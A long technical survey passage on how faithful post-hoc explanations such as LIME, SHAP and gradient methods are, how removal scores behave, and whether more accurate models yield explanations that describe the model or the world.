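In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) generated data in which three features sorted the inputs into six groups, and each group had its own rule based on three of the eight features. They then trained tree-based models and ran LIME 100 times on one input from each group. For several groups, LIME kept choosing the three sorting features and missed the ones in the group's own rule. For one input, LIME found the features in the group's rule when it sampled from a region a tenth as wide. The comparison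 assumes that the models had learned the rules behind the data, which the experiment did not establish. Still, the effect of the narrower region suggests that LIME's wide neighbourhood caused much of the problem.

### Explanations of nearby inputs

A related check compares explanations of slightly different inputs that the network puts in the same class. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, did this for neural networks on five tabular datasets. They altered each input by moving numerical values about 5% of the way towards those of another typical row and replacing categories with a probability of 5%. Their score is the average rank correlation between the original input's explanation and those of the altered inputs, and they consider explanations scoring below 0.50 highly unstable. The explanation method DeepLIFT passes the difference from a reference input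 back through the network's layers and uses no random copies of the input.

| Dataset (number of features) | LIME | SHAP | DeepLIFT | If only the top feature keeps its rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census (12) | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Bank customers (14) | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Home-equity credit (16) | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Breast cancer (15) | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
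| White wine (9) | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.30 |

LIME fell below the threshold on three datasets and SHAP on all five. These low scores could mean that the whole order of features changed, or that the dominant feature was stable and only the minor ones changed order. Vascotto and colleagues do not distinguish between these possibilities. The last column applies the formula from the previous section, 3/(n + 1), to the case in which one feature always stays first and the others are in random order. Several LIME and SHAP scores are close to that value.

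The scores also mix the explainer's sampling noise with real changes in how the network treats the neighbours. Rerunning the explainer on the original input measures the noise alone. If the explanations of neighbours differ much more than the reruns do, the next step is to repeat the removal test on a neighbour, because the network may really use different features there. DeepLIFT's high scores show that its explanations change little between neighbours, but they don't prove that the explanations are faithful.

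### Comparing explanation methods

Explainers often give different answers for the same output. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) found that LIME and KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that uses only a model's outputs, agreed much better on images than on tables or text. On images, their rank correlation was 0.90 and their agreement on the top features was 0.95. Two gradient methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, had a rank correlation of 0.001 when compared pixel by pixel.

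The high agreement between LIME and KernelSHAP should not count as two independent pieces of evidence, because both fit a linear surrogate to the network's outputs on copies with missing patches. They differ mainly in how they weight those copies. With ten features, KernelSHAP gives a copy that keeps one or nine features 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. If the network reacts strangely to grey patches, both methods can make the same mistake. LIME and SHAP also made the same mistake in the beer review with "gorgeous".

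Agreement on the top feature is better evidence when the methods work differently, as LIME and a gradient method do. Even then, it supports only the claim that the network responds to this feature. It does not show whether the feature was necessary, how much it contributed to the output, or whether the explanations are right about the minor features. To compare the minor features, we can drop the dominant one from both lists and measure agreement on the rest.

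Two methods can disagree about a feature and both be correct if they measure different things, as with "good" in the first film review. Disagreement is more worrying when the methods use the same replacement for missing features and a similar neighbourhood, but give opposite signs to a feature with a large attribution. Removing that feature alone, and then together with its likely backups, usually shows which sign fits the input.

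Averaging explanations from different models is a poor solution. Vascotto and colleagues average attributions from three kinds of model, and they acknowledge that values such as 1, 1 and −2 cancel to zero. The average also describes none of the models, so it cannot replace an explanation of the network in use.

### How far to trust the removal scores

Removal scores can also be inaccurate. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested four of them on decision trees that processed synthetic images of simple shapes, because they could identify which pixels each prediction used. Two correlation scores that should have been 1 were 0.79 and 0.78 on a black background. They fell to 0.30 and 0.49 on textured backgrounds, where blacked-out pixels look out of place. A third score, the average fall in output as regions are removed, was 0.22 on the black background and 0.23 on textured ones.

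They conclude that the scores are too unreliable for real use. That may be too strong, because their reference explanations are imperfect in some ways. The explanations identify the pixels the tree tested, but the size of each attribution depends on how well the pixel split the training data, which need not match its effect on one output. A correct explanation also need not make the output fall by exactly 1. The drop in scores between the two backgrounds is more convincing, because the same procedure produced the reference explanations both times. It suggests that a low score can reflect the network's reaction to damaged inputs.

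Hsia and colleagues built a wrapper that recognizes texts with missing words and changes the network's confidence only for those. It left the predictions and explanations for ordinary reviews unchanged, but raised the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen words from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME achieved without the wrapper. An auditor who receives a network from someone with an interest in the result should therefore not rely on removal scores alone.

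The scores can also contradict one another. One removal score is the share of words one has to remove before the decision flips. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that the explanations that do best on this score can do worst on sufficiency. Both scores can be right. If a network needs two words together, removing either one flips the decision, but neither is sufficient alone.

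A practical safeguard is to repeat each removal test with two or three ways of removing features, such as deleting them, replacing them with a neutral placeholder or substituting values from other inputs. If removing the listed features always changes the output more than removing the same number of random features, the result probably does not depend on the removal method. If the result varies with the method, the report on the explanation should include all the results.

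### Word-level explanations of language models

El Kacemi and colleagues fine-tuned LegalBERT, a language network trained on legal text, to predict alleged human-rights violations, and applied both removal scores to its SHAP explanations. Adding a penalty meant to reduce stereotypes left classification performance unchanged, but sufficiency got worse with all five random seeds and at all three thresholds. A control penalty with shuffled word pairs had the same effect. The penalty may have made SHAP less faithful, or it may have changed how the network handles fragments of text. Either way, removal scores from before a round of fine-tuning do not apply afterwards, even if accuracy stays the same.

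The network reads at most 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and about 80% of the training documents were longer. For these, El Kacemi and colleagues kept the first 256 tokens and the last 256. This allows a check with a known answer, because words in the omitted middle cannot affect the output and any attribution to them is noise or error. The check requires replacing words with a placeholder of the same length, since deleting a word near the beginning would pull text from the middle into the part that the network reads.

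LegalBERT is a classifier and far smaller than current chatbots, so the numbers measured on it do not transfer to them. The removal tests can still be used on a chatbot if there is a single number to track, such as the probability of a fixed answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Prompts often repeat information, so joint removal should cover every mention of a fact. Deleting words can also change the task, as when "not" is removed from an instruction.

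Repeated runs of LIME need more care with models that sample their answers, because both the answers and LIME's altered copies of the input can vary at random. Tracking the probability of one fixed answer avoids the randomness in the answers. If the provider shows only the text, we have to estimate this probability, p, from n repeated answers, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.5, 100 answers give a standard error of 0.05, which is small enough to detect a dominant word but far too large to detect a minor word that changes the probability by 0.01.

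The checks above apply to attributions for words in the prompt. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* notes that removal scores do not suit explanations in natural language, such as a model's own account of its reasons. Such an account does not specify which input words to remove, so it needs other tests.

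## Whether more accurate networks get more faithful explanations

Accuracy compares a network's outputs with the true labels. Faithfulness doesn't depend on those labels, so an explanation can be faithful even when the network's output is wrong. For example, the film-review model with three rules gives the unfavourable review "The movie was not nice" a favourable score of 0.7 because it contains the word "nice." An explanation that names "nice" describes the model correctly and shows a developer what to fix.

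An accurate model with an unfaithful explanation is more dangerous than the reverse, because good predictions make people trust the explanation. Naylor, French and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, trained classifiers to predict from admission notes whether a patient would die in hospital. A logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.811, better than a random forest's 0.793, and its coefficients show how much each word contributed. For one patient, SHAP's list of top words differed from the true list by one word, while LIME's shared only two words with it, "intubated" and the stem of "unresponsive". One patient is too few to estimate an error rate, and a logistic regression is not a neural network, but a doctor could not have told from the model's accuracy that LIME's list was mostly wrong.

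Naylor and colleagues also scored the explanations by infidelity, which measures how badly the attributions predict the effect of random input noise on the output. BigBird, a language network for long texts, had the highest AUC (0.836) but also the worst infidelity, at 0.034 or more, compared with about 0.002 for the logistic regression. This comparison is too weak to establish the trade-off they describe between performance and explanation quality, because they used different explainers for the two models and added the noise to different kinds of numbers. For the logistic regression, infidelity was 0.00195 for LIME, 0.00192 for the true contributions and 0.00184 for SHAP. LIME's errors therefore barely affected its score, and SHAP scored better than the true contributions, which Naylor and colleagues call counterintuitive.

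*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that two measures of faithfulness can give higher scores to opposite explanations of the same output. Any claim that accuracy helps or harms explanations therefore has to specify which measure it relies on.

### Changing how the network is trained

Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, studied this relationship in an existing collection of 30,000 small image networks. The networks share a random seed and an architecture with 4,970 adjustable values and three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. They differ in their training settings, such as the rule for updating those values. The makers of the collection drew these settings at random, so Karimi and colleagues could analyze each setting like a treatment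 in a medical trial.

For a given image, they measured how much the prediction differs between networks trained with one value of a setting and networks trained with other values. They did the same for the explanation, then correlated the two differences. If explanations follow predictions, a setting that changes the prediction a lot should also change the explanation a lot. As an ideal case, they used a dummy explanation that copies the prediction, which gives a correlation of 1.

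They repeated this in eight bands of accuracy, on four image datasets. For two gradient methods, the plain gradient and integrated gradients, the correlation rose with accuracy but remained moderate. (A figure caption in the paper mentions a lower correlation among the most accurate 1% of networks, which is hard to square with the text.)

A setting can influence an explanation either by changing the prediction or by a route that bypasses it. To separate the two routes, Karimi and colleagues shuffled the predictions, recomputed the explanations for them and measured the correlation again. The drop in correlation roughly estimates how much of the influence runs through the prediction. The explainers fell further behind the ideal case as accuracy rose. For two other methods, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the influence bypassed the prediction.

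The experiment does not establish that explanations become less faithful as networks become more accurate. Accurate networks mostly agree on the right answer, so their predictions differ little. Suppose two networks name a bird correctly, one by its plumage and the other by a watermark. Faithful explanations of the two should differ even though the predictions don't, but this method would treat that difference as a fault in the explainer. An explanation that just copied the prediction would track the output perfectly but give no reason for it. The results do show that explanations of accurate networks vary for reasons other than the prediction, but not whether those reasons lie in the networks' computations or in the explainers.

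Karimi and colleagues did not test LIME. They leave surrogate methods and Shapley values to future work, along with larger networks.

Training can also target explanation quality directly, which can change explanation scores greatly with little effect on accuracy. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, add a training penalty that favours networks whose post-hoc explanations fit well or stay stable, and report that both properties improve. A workshop version, *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019), gives the accuracies. On a medical dataset, accuracy was 83.0% without a penalty and 83.4% with the penalty for fit, a difference within the reported variation. On handwritten digits, the penalty for stability left accuracy at 99%, while the average distance between explanations of neighbouring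 inputs fell from 6.94 to 0.0008.

### Adding a feature without changing accuracy

Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* that giving a model personal attributes, such as age or a test result, can affect its accuracy and its explanation scores differently. They compare a generic model with a personalized one that also receives these attributes. They score explanations by comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In this paper, comprehensiveness is the share of inputs whose predicted class changes when the top feature is removed, and sufficiency is the share whose predicted class changes when only that feature is kept.

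One proof uses two independent features between −0.5 and 0.5, and the label is 1 if their sum is positive. The generic model predicts the label from this sum, and the personalized model predicts it from an attribute that equals the label, so both are always right.

| | Generic model | Personalized model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Class changes when only the top feature remains | 25% | 0% |
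| Class changes when the top feature is missing | 25% | 50% |

Both explanation scores improve because one feature now carries the whole output. Without it, the personalized model can only guess.

Another theorem goes in the opposite direction. Cornelis and colleagues illustrate it with a model that detects pneumonia perfectly from chest X-ray findings. Adding the patient's white blood cell count leaves accuracy unchanged, but the model now splits importance between the two features. In the proof, the top feature alone preserves the class in both models, so sufficiency stays the same. Removing the top feature changes the class for half of the inputs in the generic model but only a quarter in the personalized one, so comprehensiveness gets worse. (The quarter is right if a random value replaces the missing feature. The proof makes the two features identical, so after a plain deletion the other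 feature would preserve the class every time. The theorem holds either way.)

Cornelis and colleagues call the second explanation worse because it no longer singles out what drives the decision. It may still be faithful, because the personalized model uses both features and the explanation divides importance between them. Comprehensiveness fell because each feature can compensate when the other is removed, which is a property of the model rather than the explanation.

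In a third construction, personalization improves the explanation scores for one group of people and worsens them for another, even though both models are perfectly accurate for everyone. Cornelis and colleagues proved a firmer link between accuracy and explanation scores for one setting, where the outcome is a weighted sum of independent features plus noise and both models predict as well as possible. In that setting, any change in a group's prediction error must come with a change in at least one of the two explanation scores. The theorem does not establish that the scores must improve when the predictions do.

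They then trained deep networks to predict how long intensive-care patients would stay in hospital, with and without age and race as inputs, and explained them with integrated gradients. Adding age and race improved predictions slightly in all four groups, but comprehensiveness got worse in both groups of older patients and better in both groups of younger ones. When the networks only had to predict whether the stay would exceed three days, adding age and race raised the error rate for younger non-white patients by 2.2 percentage points, while both explanation scores improved. This second result is weak evidence, since Cornelis and colleagues calculate that any test for an effect as small as their chosen threshold would be wrong at least 40% of the time on these data.

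### Three comparisons on tabular data

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time, on 32 datasets. The models were logistic regressions, random forests and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another; none were neural networks. For each dataset, they chose up to five inputs per class that all three models got right and up to five that all three got wrong.

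Their main faithfulness score correlates the attributions with the change in output when features go missing, so 1 is best and −1 is worst. These are average scores for four ranges of the models' F₁ score, with the sign restored because the paper's table reverses it:

| F₁ score of the models | LIME, right outputs | LIME, wrong outputs | SHAP, right outputs | SHAP, wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
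| 50–55% | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 70–75% | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 85–90% | −0.08 | −0.02 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 95–100% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

SHAP's scores fall as the models become more accurate, while LIME's show no steady trend. The rows contain different datasets, so the fall may be due more to the data than to accuracy. Comparing right and wrong outputs within a row is fairer. Those differences are mostly small, although among the best models LIME scored twice as high on the wrong outputs. Feature ablation averaged between 0.79 and 0.99 throughout, but this is weak evidence that its explanations are faithful, because ablation and the score rely on nearly the same procedure.

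LIME's low scores may come from its settings. Pereira and colleagues used 200 altered copies and a kernel width of 0.1 for tables with as many as 1,776 columns. A surrogate with more coefficients than copies can fit the copies in many ways. LIME was the most stable of the three explainers under small changes to the input, so stability and faithfulness ranked them differently.

The benchmark measures how widely an explanation spreads attribution over the features, using the entropy of the features' shares. An entropy of H corresponds to e^H equally important features. For correct outputs, LIME's average entropy rose from 2.56 (about 13 features) in the lowest F₁ range to 4.21 (about 67) in the highest. With feature ablation, the count rose from about 6 features to about 10. The more accurate models therefore did not look more dominated by a few features, but datasets with more columns also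 had higher entropy (correlation 0.71). Pereira and colleagues conclude that dataset complexity probably matters more for explanation quality than model performance does.

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) included a neural network in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*. They predicted malnutrition levels in Madagascar from 83 features, with only 253 records. Their audit measures how stable an explanation is when they add noise to the input, then averages that stability with a fidelity score to produce a "trust score".

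The fidelity score needs care. It is 1 minus the relative change in output after average values replace the top features. Ralinirina and colleagues interpret a score near 1 as evidence that those features matter, but by their formula it means that replacing them changed almost nothing. Subtracting the published scores from 1 recovers the change:

| Model | AUC | Change without SHAP's top 3 | Change without LIME's top 3 | Change without 82 features |
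|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.999 | 14% | 13% | 24% |
| XGBoost | 0.992 | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Neural network | 0.999 | 16% | 2% | 27% |
| Neural network, regularized | 0.888 | 5% | 2% | 20% |

For the accurate neural network, LIME's top three features hardly affected the output, while SHAP's top three had about ten times the effect. LIME nevertheless has the higher published trust score, 0.812 against SHAP's 0.729. Three models with an AUC above 0.99 had explanations of very different quality.

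The last row shows the same kind of network after stronger measures against overfitting, which lowered its accuracy. SHAP's top three features account for about 61% of the full change in the more accurate network and 27% in the less accurate one. For LIME, the shares are 6% and 12%. The direction of the link with accuracy depends on the explainer here, though 30 explained inputs are too few to be conclusive.

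XGBoost's output changed by 38% whether three features were missing or 82. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, arguing that the output shifts by about the same amount whichever features go missing. A few dominant features would produce the same pattern, because once they are gone, removing the others changes little. Replacing three random features would distinguish the two accounts, since the output should again change by about 38% if overconfidence is the cause, but much less if a few features dominate.

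Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, held accuracy roughly constant instead. They trained 85 models on California house prices and 85 on wine quality, and kept those whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best. The candidates included neural networks, but none met this threshold. The final sets contain 16 boosting models for houses, and 27 boosting models and tree ensembles for wine.

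Their main score is the rank correlation between the attributions and the change in output when each feature shifts by the same amount. It averaged 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on the house data, but only 0.29 for SHAP and 0.31 for LIME on the wine data. Among the wine models, which were similarly accurate, SHAP's score ranged from 0.20 to 0.35. The dataset affected the scores more than the choice of model did, as Pereira and colleagues also found.

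On the house data, the top of the explainers' feature rankings was more reliable than the rest. For both explainers, the top feature moved the output more than the bottom one in 94% of cases. But about 30% of the features the explainers treated as irrelevant still moved the output or the explanation noticeably. For SHAP, the ratio between the top two attributions did not match the ratio between those features' effects in about half of the cases.

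With LIME, nearly every pair of models had the same top feature, while with SHAP the top features differed about 10% of the time on the housing data and 12% on the wine data. Spieker and colleagues don't determine whether one feature dominates all the models or LIME obscures differences between them. Their wine results give some reason to doubt LIME's explanations, because its top feature was almost always the same across the 27 models, yet in 20% of cases shifting that feature changed the output less than shifting the bottom feature did. However, a tree's output is constant between its thresholds, so a small shift in an important feature may not change it.

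### One strong feature or many interactions

More accurate networks could plausibly get more faithful explanations, because their accuracy may come from relying on one strong feature, which an explainer can easily identify. Their explanations could also be less faithful, because the accuracy may instead come from combining many features in ways that a linear surrogate misses.

Equally accurate networks can get faithful or unfaithful explanations, so accuracy does not help us predict which explanation will fail. A network can be 100% accurate on labels that depend on a single word, and a linear surrogate then fits it perfectly. A network can also be 100% accurate on labels that depend on whether exactly one of two words is present, as in the earlier example, where the surrogate's R² is 0.

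Eshbaugh's experiments show that neither argument holds in general. In one, a network learned the curve x·sin(x) with an R² of 0.98 against the true values, but a linear surrogate for the whole range had an R² of about zero against the network. The surrogate failed because the curve bends, even though the network had only one feature. A local surrogate would do better on a short stretch of the curve. In another experiment, on medical costs, a linear surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92 but lost the network's accuracy advantage over linear regression. The network predicted the true costs with an R² of 0.87, linear regression with 0.78 and the surrogate with only 0.67.

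A surrogate's fit to the network can also stay the same when the network becomes much less accurate. Eshbaugh trained a network on California homes in middle-income areas and tested it on homes in the highest-income areas. The network's typical error rose from 0.519 to 0.927, but the surrogate's R² against the network stayed at about 0.65.

Most of the studies above cannot distinguish the effect of a strong feature from that of interactions. Karimi and colleagues measured neither. Pereira and colleagues measured concentration, but only through the explainers' attributions, which may themselves be unreliable. To make the distinction, Ralinirina and colleagues would need to remove random features, and Spieker and colleagues would need to shift features in pairs. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos attribute the poor fit of their surrogates on some datasets to intricate decision boundaries. They do not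 compare the fit with the networks' accuracy, and a more complex network is not necessarily more accurate.

The constructions by Cornelis and colleagues separate the two cases, because anyone can read off which features each model uses. But they prove only what is possible, not what usually happens in trained networks. Planted-feature tests can track a network as it learns to use a known mark, but they leave out accuracy that comes from interactions between features.

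A more direct test would be to save one network at several stages of training and explain the same inputs with the same settings each time, so that the data and the explainer stay fixed while accuracy rises. At each stage, the tester would record the effect of removing the top feature alone, the effects of removing the leading features in pairs, and how well the surrogate fits new copies. If the top feature's effect grows and the effect of removing each pair equals the sum of the separate effects, the network is gaining accuracy from one strong feature. If the joint effects increasingly differ from that sum, it is gaining accuracy from interactions, and a linear surrogate should fit less well.

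## Whether an accurate network's explanation describes the world

A faithful explanation shows that a network relies on a feature. Many users also conclude that the feature matters in reality. Suppose a bank's network predicts which customers will leave, and the number of complaints gets the largest attribution. The bank may conclude that complaints show who is about to leave, but the explanation describes only the network, not the customers.

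An accurate network's explanation describes the world only if three conditions hold. The network must have learned something close to the true relation between the features and the outcome. The explanation must be faithful to the network, which the network's accuracy doesn't guarantee. And the features it identifies as important must not be standing in for other features that usually change with them.

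Even then, the conclusion is only about an association. Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, describe a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients if they had asthma. The pattern was real, but researchers traced it to the medicine that asthma patients received. An explanation that asthma lowers the risk would correctly describe both the model and the hospital's records, but using it to decide whom to treat would be dangerous.

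### How common the inference is

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business-research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. SHAP appeared in 94% of the papers and LIME in 13%, with some using both. Overall, 42.5% of the papers treated explanations of a model as evidence about the data, compared with 16.1% of those in the leading journals.

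A paper counted only if it never limited its claims to the model, described the real outcome as depending on the features, and based practical recommendations on the explanations. A claim that the features were associated with the outcome was enough, even without a claim of causation. The problem in some of these papers may be loose wording more than loose reasoning, but that makes no difference to a manager who follows their recommendations.

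### Data with a known process

To see how often such conclusions would be wrong, Wang and colleagues generated 81 datasets from known formulas. Each dataset had 5,000 rows and a yes-or-no outcome. The formulas had 10, 20 or 30 features and up to ten squared terms and ten interactions. In two thirds of the datasets, one column was a partial or full copy of another. For each dataset, the researchers tried several kinds of model, including neural networks, and explained the most accurate one.

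They used two scores. Direction alignment is the share of cases in which the explanation correctly shows whether raising a feature raises or lowers the true outcome. For strength alignment, they applied the same explainer to the trained model and to the true formula, ranked the features by average absolute attribution in each, and calculated the rank correlation between the two.

Both scores were high on average, and SHAP did better than LIME. On the worst datasets, however, LIME's direction alignment fell to about 0.5, which is no better than chance, and SHAP's strength alignment also fell to about 0.5, which means its ranking was badly out of order. The direction scores cover the five features with the largest attributions, so LIME's failures weren't limited to minor features.

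If LIME distorts the trained model and the true formula in the same way, the distortions cancel in strength alignment but not in direction alignment, which compares the explanation with the outcome itself. This may be why LIME's worst results were in direction.

In a separate test, the researchers varied the settings and the amount of training data to produce XGBoost models in four bands of accuracy between 70% and 90%. SHAP's direction alignment rose by an average of 0.104 with each five-point step up in accuracy, or about 0.3 from the lowest band to the highest. These models were not neural networks, but the argument that follows applies to any model.

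Wang and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a model's explanation to describe the world. An explanation describes the model, so if the model has missed the true relation, even a perfect explanation describes the wrong one. But many different models fit a limited amount of noisy data about equally well, so we cannot determine from accuracy which of them resembles reality.

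"Necessary" is a little too strong if it refers to raw accuracy, because a network could learn the true relation perfectly and still score badly if chance decides many of the outcomes. In a demonstration with simulated app downloads, Wang and colleagues' model was right only 72% of the time, and they attribute much of the shortfall to random noise they had added to the outcome. A better measure is how close the network comes to the best achievable accuracy, though this is rarely known outside a simulation. In the 81 datasets the noise was small, so accuracy was a reasonable guide.

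### A hundred physics formulas

Aldeia and de França ran a similar test with 100 formulas from physics. They generated 1,000 noise-free training rows per formula and trained ten kinds of model, from linear regression to a neural network. Two were symbolic regression programs, which search for a formula that fits the data. They again got the reference explanation by applying the same explainer to the true formula.

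For single predictions, nearly every combination of model and explainer, even those with inaccurate models, gave attributions that pointed in almost the same direction as the reference (cosine similarity close to 1). The sizes of the attributions were harder to get right, and models that were both accurate and flexible did best. So an inaccurate model may be enough to learn whether a feature raises or lowers the outcome, but not by how much.

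LIME was the exception, because its error in size was about the same for every model. This is odd, since at least one symbolic regression program recovered the exact formula for about 42% of the formulas. In those cases LIME explained the same function twice, so only its random sampling could make the two explanations differ. Sampling noise, which a better model can't remove, therefore probably accounts for much of LIME's error here.

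The similarity scores for whole datasets look better than they are, because even random attributions scored between 0.80 and 0.90. Importances averaged over a dataset are usually positive, and two lists of positive numbers tend to have a high cosine similarity. For example, the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 rank the features in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.71.

One of four harder formulas depends on only one of five features, through a rapidly oscillating cosine, and no model learned it. A symbolic regression program returned a sum of nine cosines that used all five features. For some inputs, the slopes of this sum were zero for the feature that mattered and large for one or two that didn't. An explanation can describe such a model exactly and still name a dominant feature that has no effect in reality.

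Another of the four formulas had the opposite problem. One program fitted it with an error that rounded to zero, but its models' SHAP values had a median cosine similarity of −0.61 with the true formula's. Aldeia and de França suggest that a model can match the test data without reproducing the true function everywhere. Noise in the SHAP estimates could also explain the mismatch, since the same models' slopes matched the true ones almost perfectly.

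### Two nearly identical columns

Suppose a table of house sales has two columns for floor area, one from the land registry and one from the seller's advertisement. Both are standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.995. The price, on the same scale, equals the registry area plus random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5.

Three networks learn to predict the price. One uses only the registry area, another uses only the advertised area, and the last averages the two. For a house that is one standard deviation larger than average in both columns, SHAP gives these attributions if it replaces missing values with the average:

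| What the network uses | R² for the price | Registry area | Advertised area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry area | 0.800 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Advertised area | 0.792 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Average of both | 0.798 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With 100 test houses, the expected difference in squared error between the first two networks is about as large as its standard error, so the worse network could easily have the lower test error. The expected difference would reach two standard errors with about 400 houses.

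All three explanations are faithful, and removing the columns one at a time would confirm them. But a reader of the first would conclude that the registry area dominates and the advertised area is irrelevant, and a reader of the second would conclude the reverse. A zero in either explanation shows only that this network did not use the column, which may still carry information about prices.

If every network also had a feature with an attribution of 0.6, that feature would rank second in the first two networks' explanations and first in the averaging network's. Splitting a signal between two columns can therefore make a dominant feature look less important without changing how well the network predicts.

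One useful check is to treat closely related columns as a single feature. Floor area then gets 1.0 in all three explanations, so the conclusion that it matters no longer depends on the choice of network. Another is to drop a column and retrain. Without the registry area, R² falls only from 0.800 to 0.792, which shows that the advertised area can replace it. Retraining produces a different network, but that doesn't matter here because the question is about the data.

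Neither check shows which of the two areas buyers respond to. Finding out would require enough sales in which the registry and the advertisement list different areas. LIME's altered copies vary the two columns independently, but the network supplies the outputs for those copies, so they provide no new information about buyers.

Wang and colleagues found that correlation between features reduced the accuracy of explanations more than any other property of the data did. In a third of their datasets, one column was an exact copy of another, so some of the errors were unavoidable.

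### Agreement between equally accurate models

In practice, the true formula is unknown, but researchers can train several models and compare their explanations. Wang and colleagues took the ten best models for each dataset, all within three percentage points of one another in accuracy, and ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value. A feature's rank typically varied across models by about a tenth of the number of features. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first for one model and eleventh for another.

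The ranking was more often right where the ten models agreed on it. Across datasets, the correlation between agreement and strength alignment was 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. For direction alignment, it was only 0.33 and 0.22. Agreement between the models' predictions was nearly uncorrelated with strength alignment (0.09 and 0.02), which fits the house example, where the networks predict nearly the same prices for different reasons.

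Disagreement between the networks' explanations is therefore a useful warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because every network can rely on the same stand-in. If the table contained only the advertised area, all the networks would rely on it, and their explanations would agree perfectly.

Averaging the ten models' explanations is not a reliable fix either. Wang and colleagues report in their main text that averaging improved SHAP's direction alignment, but in their appendix they report that it made the alignment significantly worse. In any case, many poor results remained.

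Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, used agreement itself as the measure of quality. They took 25 tabular datasets, lowered the models' accuracy by cutting the training data, and refitted each model on 200 random samples at every size. The models were logistic regressions, random forests, XGBoost and additive models, with no neural networks. They computed two metrics:

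- pMode is the share of refits that give the most common ranking of the top three features.
- WKT10 compares the top ten features between every pair of refits. It counts the swaps needed to turn one ranking into the other, and a swap that involves rank k costs 1/k, so changes near the top matter most. A score of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means opposite ones.

Both metrics rose with accuracy. When accuracy was low (an F₁ score between 0.5 and 0.65), SHAP applied to XGBoost scored best. When the F₁ score was above 0.8, logistic regression coefficients gave the most consistent rankings for whole datasets, and SHAP applied to random forests did so for single predictions. SHAP also beat LIME on single predictions for both kinds of tree model. Liu and Udell therefore recommend the simpler method when every model predicts well.

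They present pMode as an upper limit on the chance of getting the true ranking. If the most common ranking appears in 60% of refits, the true one can't appear in more than 60%. But the true ranking may not appear at all, so an explanation can be wrong every time and still have a high pMode. For example, a model that picked the advertised area every time would have a perfect pMode.

The link with accuracy is also hard to interpret. Models trained on smaller samples are less accurate and vary more between refits, so both metrics could rise with accuracy just because the models had more data.

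### Agreement with experts

For images, researchers often compare an explanation with the region that an expert considers relevant. Jia, Frank and colleagues made this comparison for seven networks and four gradient-based explainers in *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*. One of their two datasets contained photographs of 200 bird species, with a box drawn around each bird. The other contained 534 images in which experts had marked every pixel that belonged to a kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer. They scored the explanations by AUC, which here measures how well the attributions separate pixels inside the marked region from pixels outside it.

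More accurate networks tended to score higher. The correlation between accuracy and score ranged from 0.52 to 0.75 for the birds and from 0.67 to 0.79 for the trees, depending on the explainer. With only seven networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only one of the eight correlations did. For the birds, ResNet-50 was slightly less accurate than the most accurate network, Inception-V3 (75.8% against 76.5%), but scored higher with all four explainers.

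Many of the scores were close to the 0.5 that guessing would give. AlexNet recognised the trees with 92.6% accuracy, but one explainer's maps for it scored 0.47.

Jia and colleagues also followed each network through 50 rounds of training. Accuracy and explanation score rose together for every network and explainer, although the lowest correlation was only 0.21. Two quantities that both improve during training will correlate even if neither affects the other.

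They then used the explanations to decide which stage of training to keep. They trained on a fifth of the tree images, set aside a tenth for choosing among the 50 saved versions, and tested on the rest. Each version received a combined score:

α · accuracy + (1 − α) · explanation score

At the best α for each network, test accuracy was up to 0.9 percentage points higher than when choosing by accuracy alone, though SqueezeNet gained nothing. These gains are somewhat inflated because the best α is known only after seeing the test results. The best single value for all seven networks, α = 0.8, gave an average gain of 0.27 points, or about one image in a test set of roughly 374. Choosing by explanation score alone lowered Inception-V3's accuracy by more than five points.

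Agreement with experts measures plausibility, unless we know that the network uses the same evidence as the experts. A network might recognise kahikatea by the ground they grow on. A faithful explanation would then highlight the ground and agree poorly with the experts, while an explainer that highlights anything tree-shaped would agree well. The correlation in Jia and colleagues' results could mean that accurate networks rely more on the trees, that the explainers work better on accurate networks, or both.

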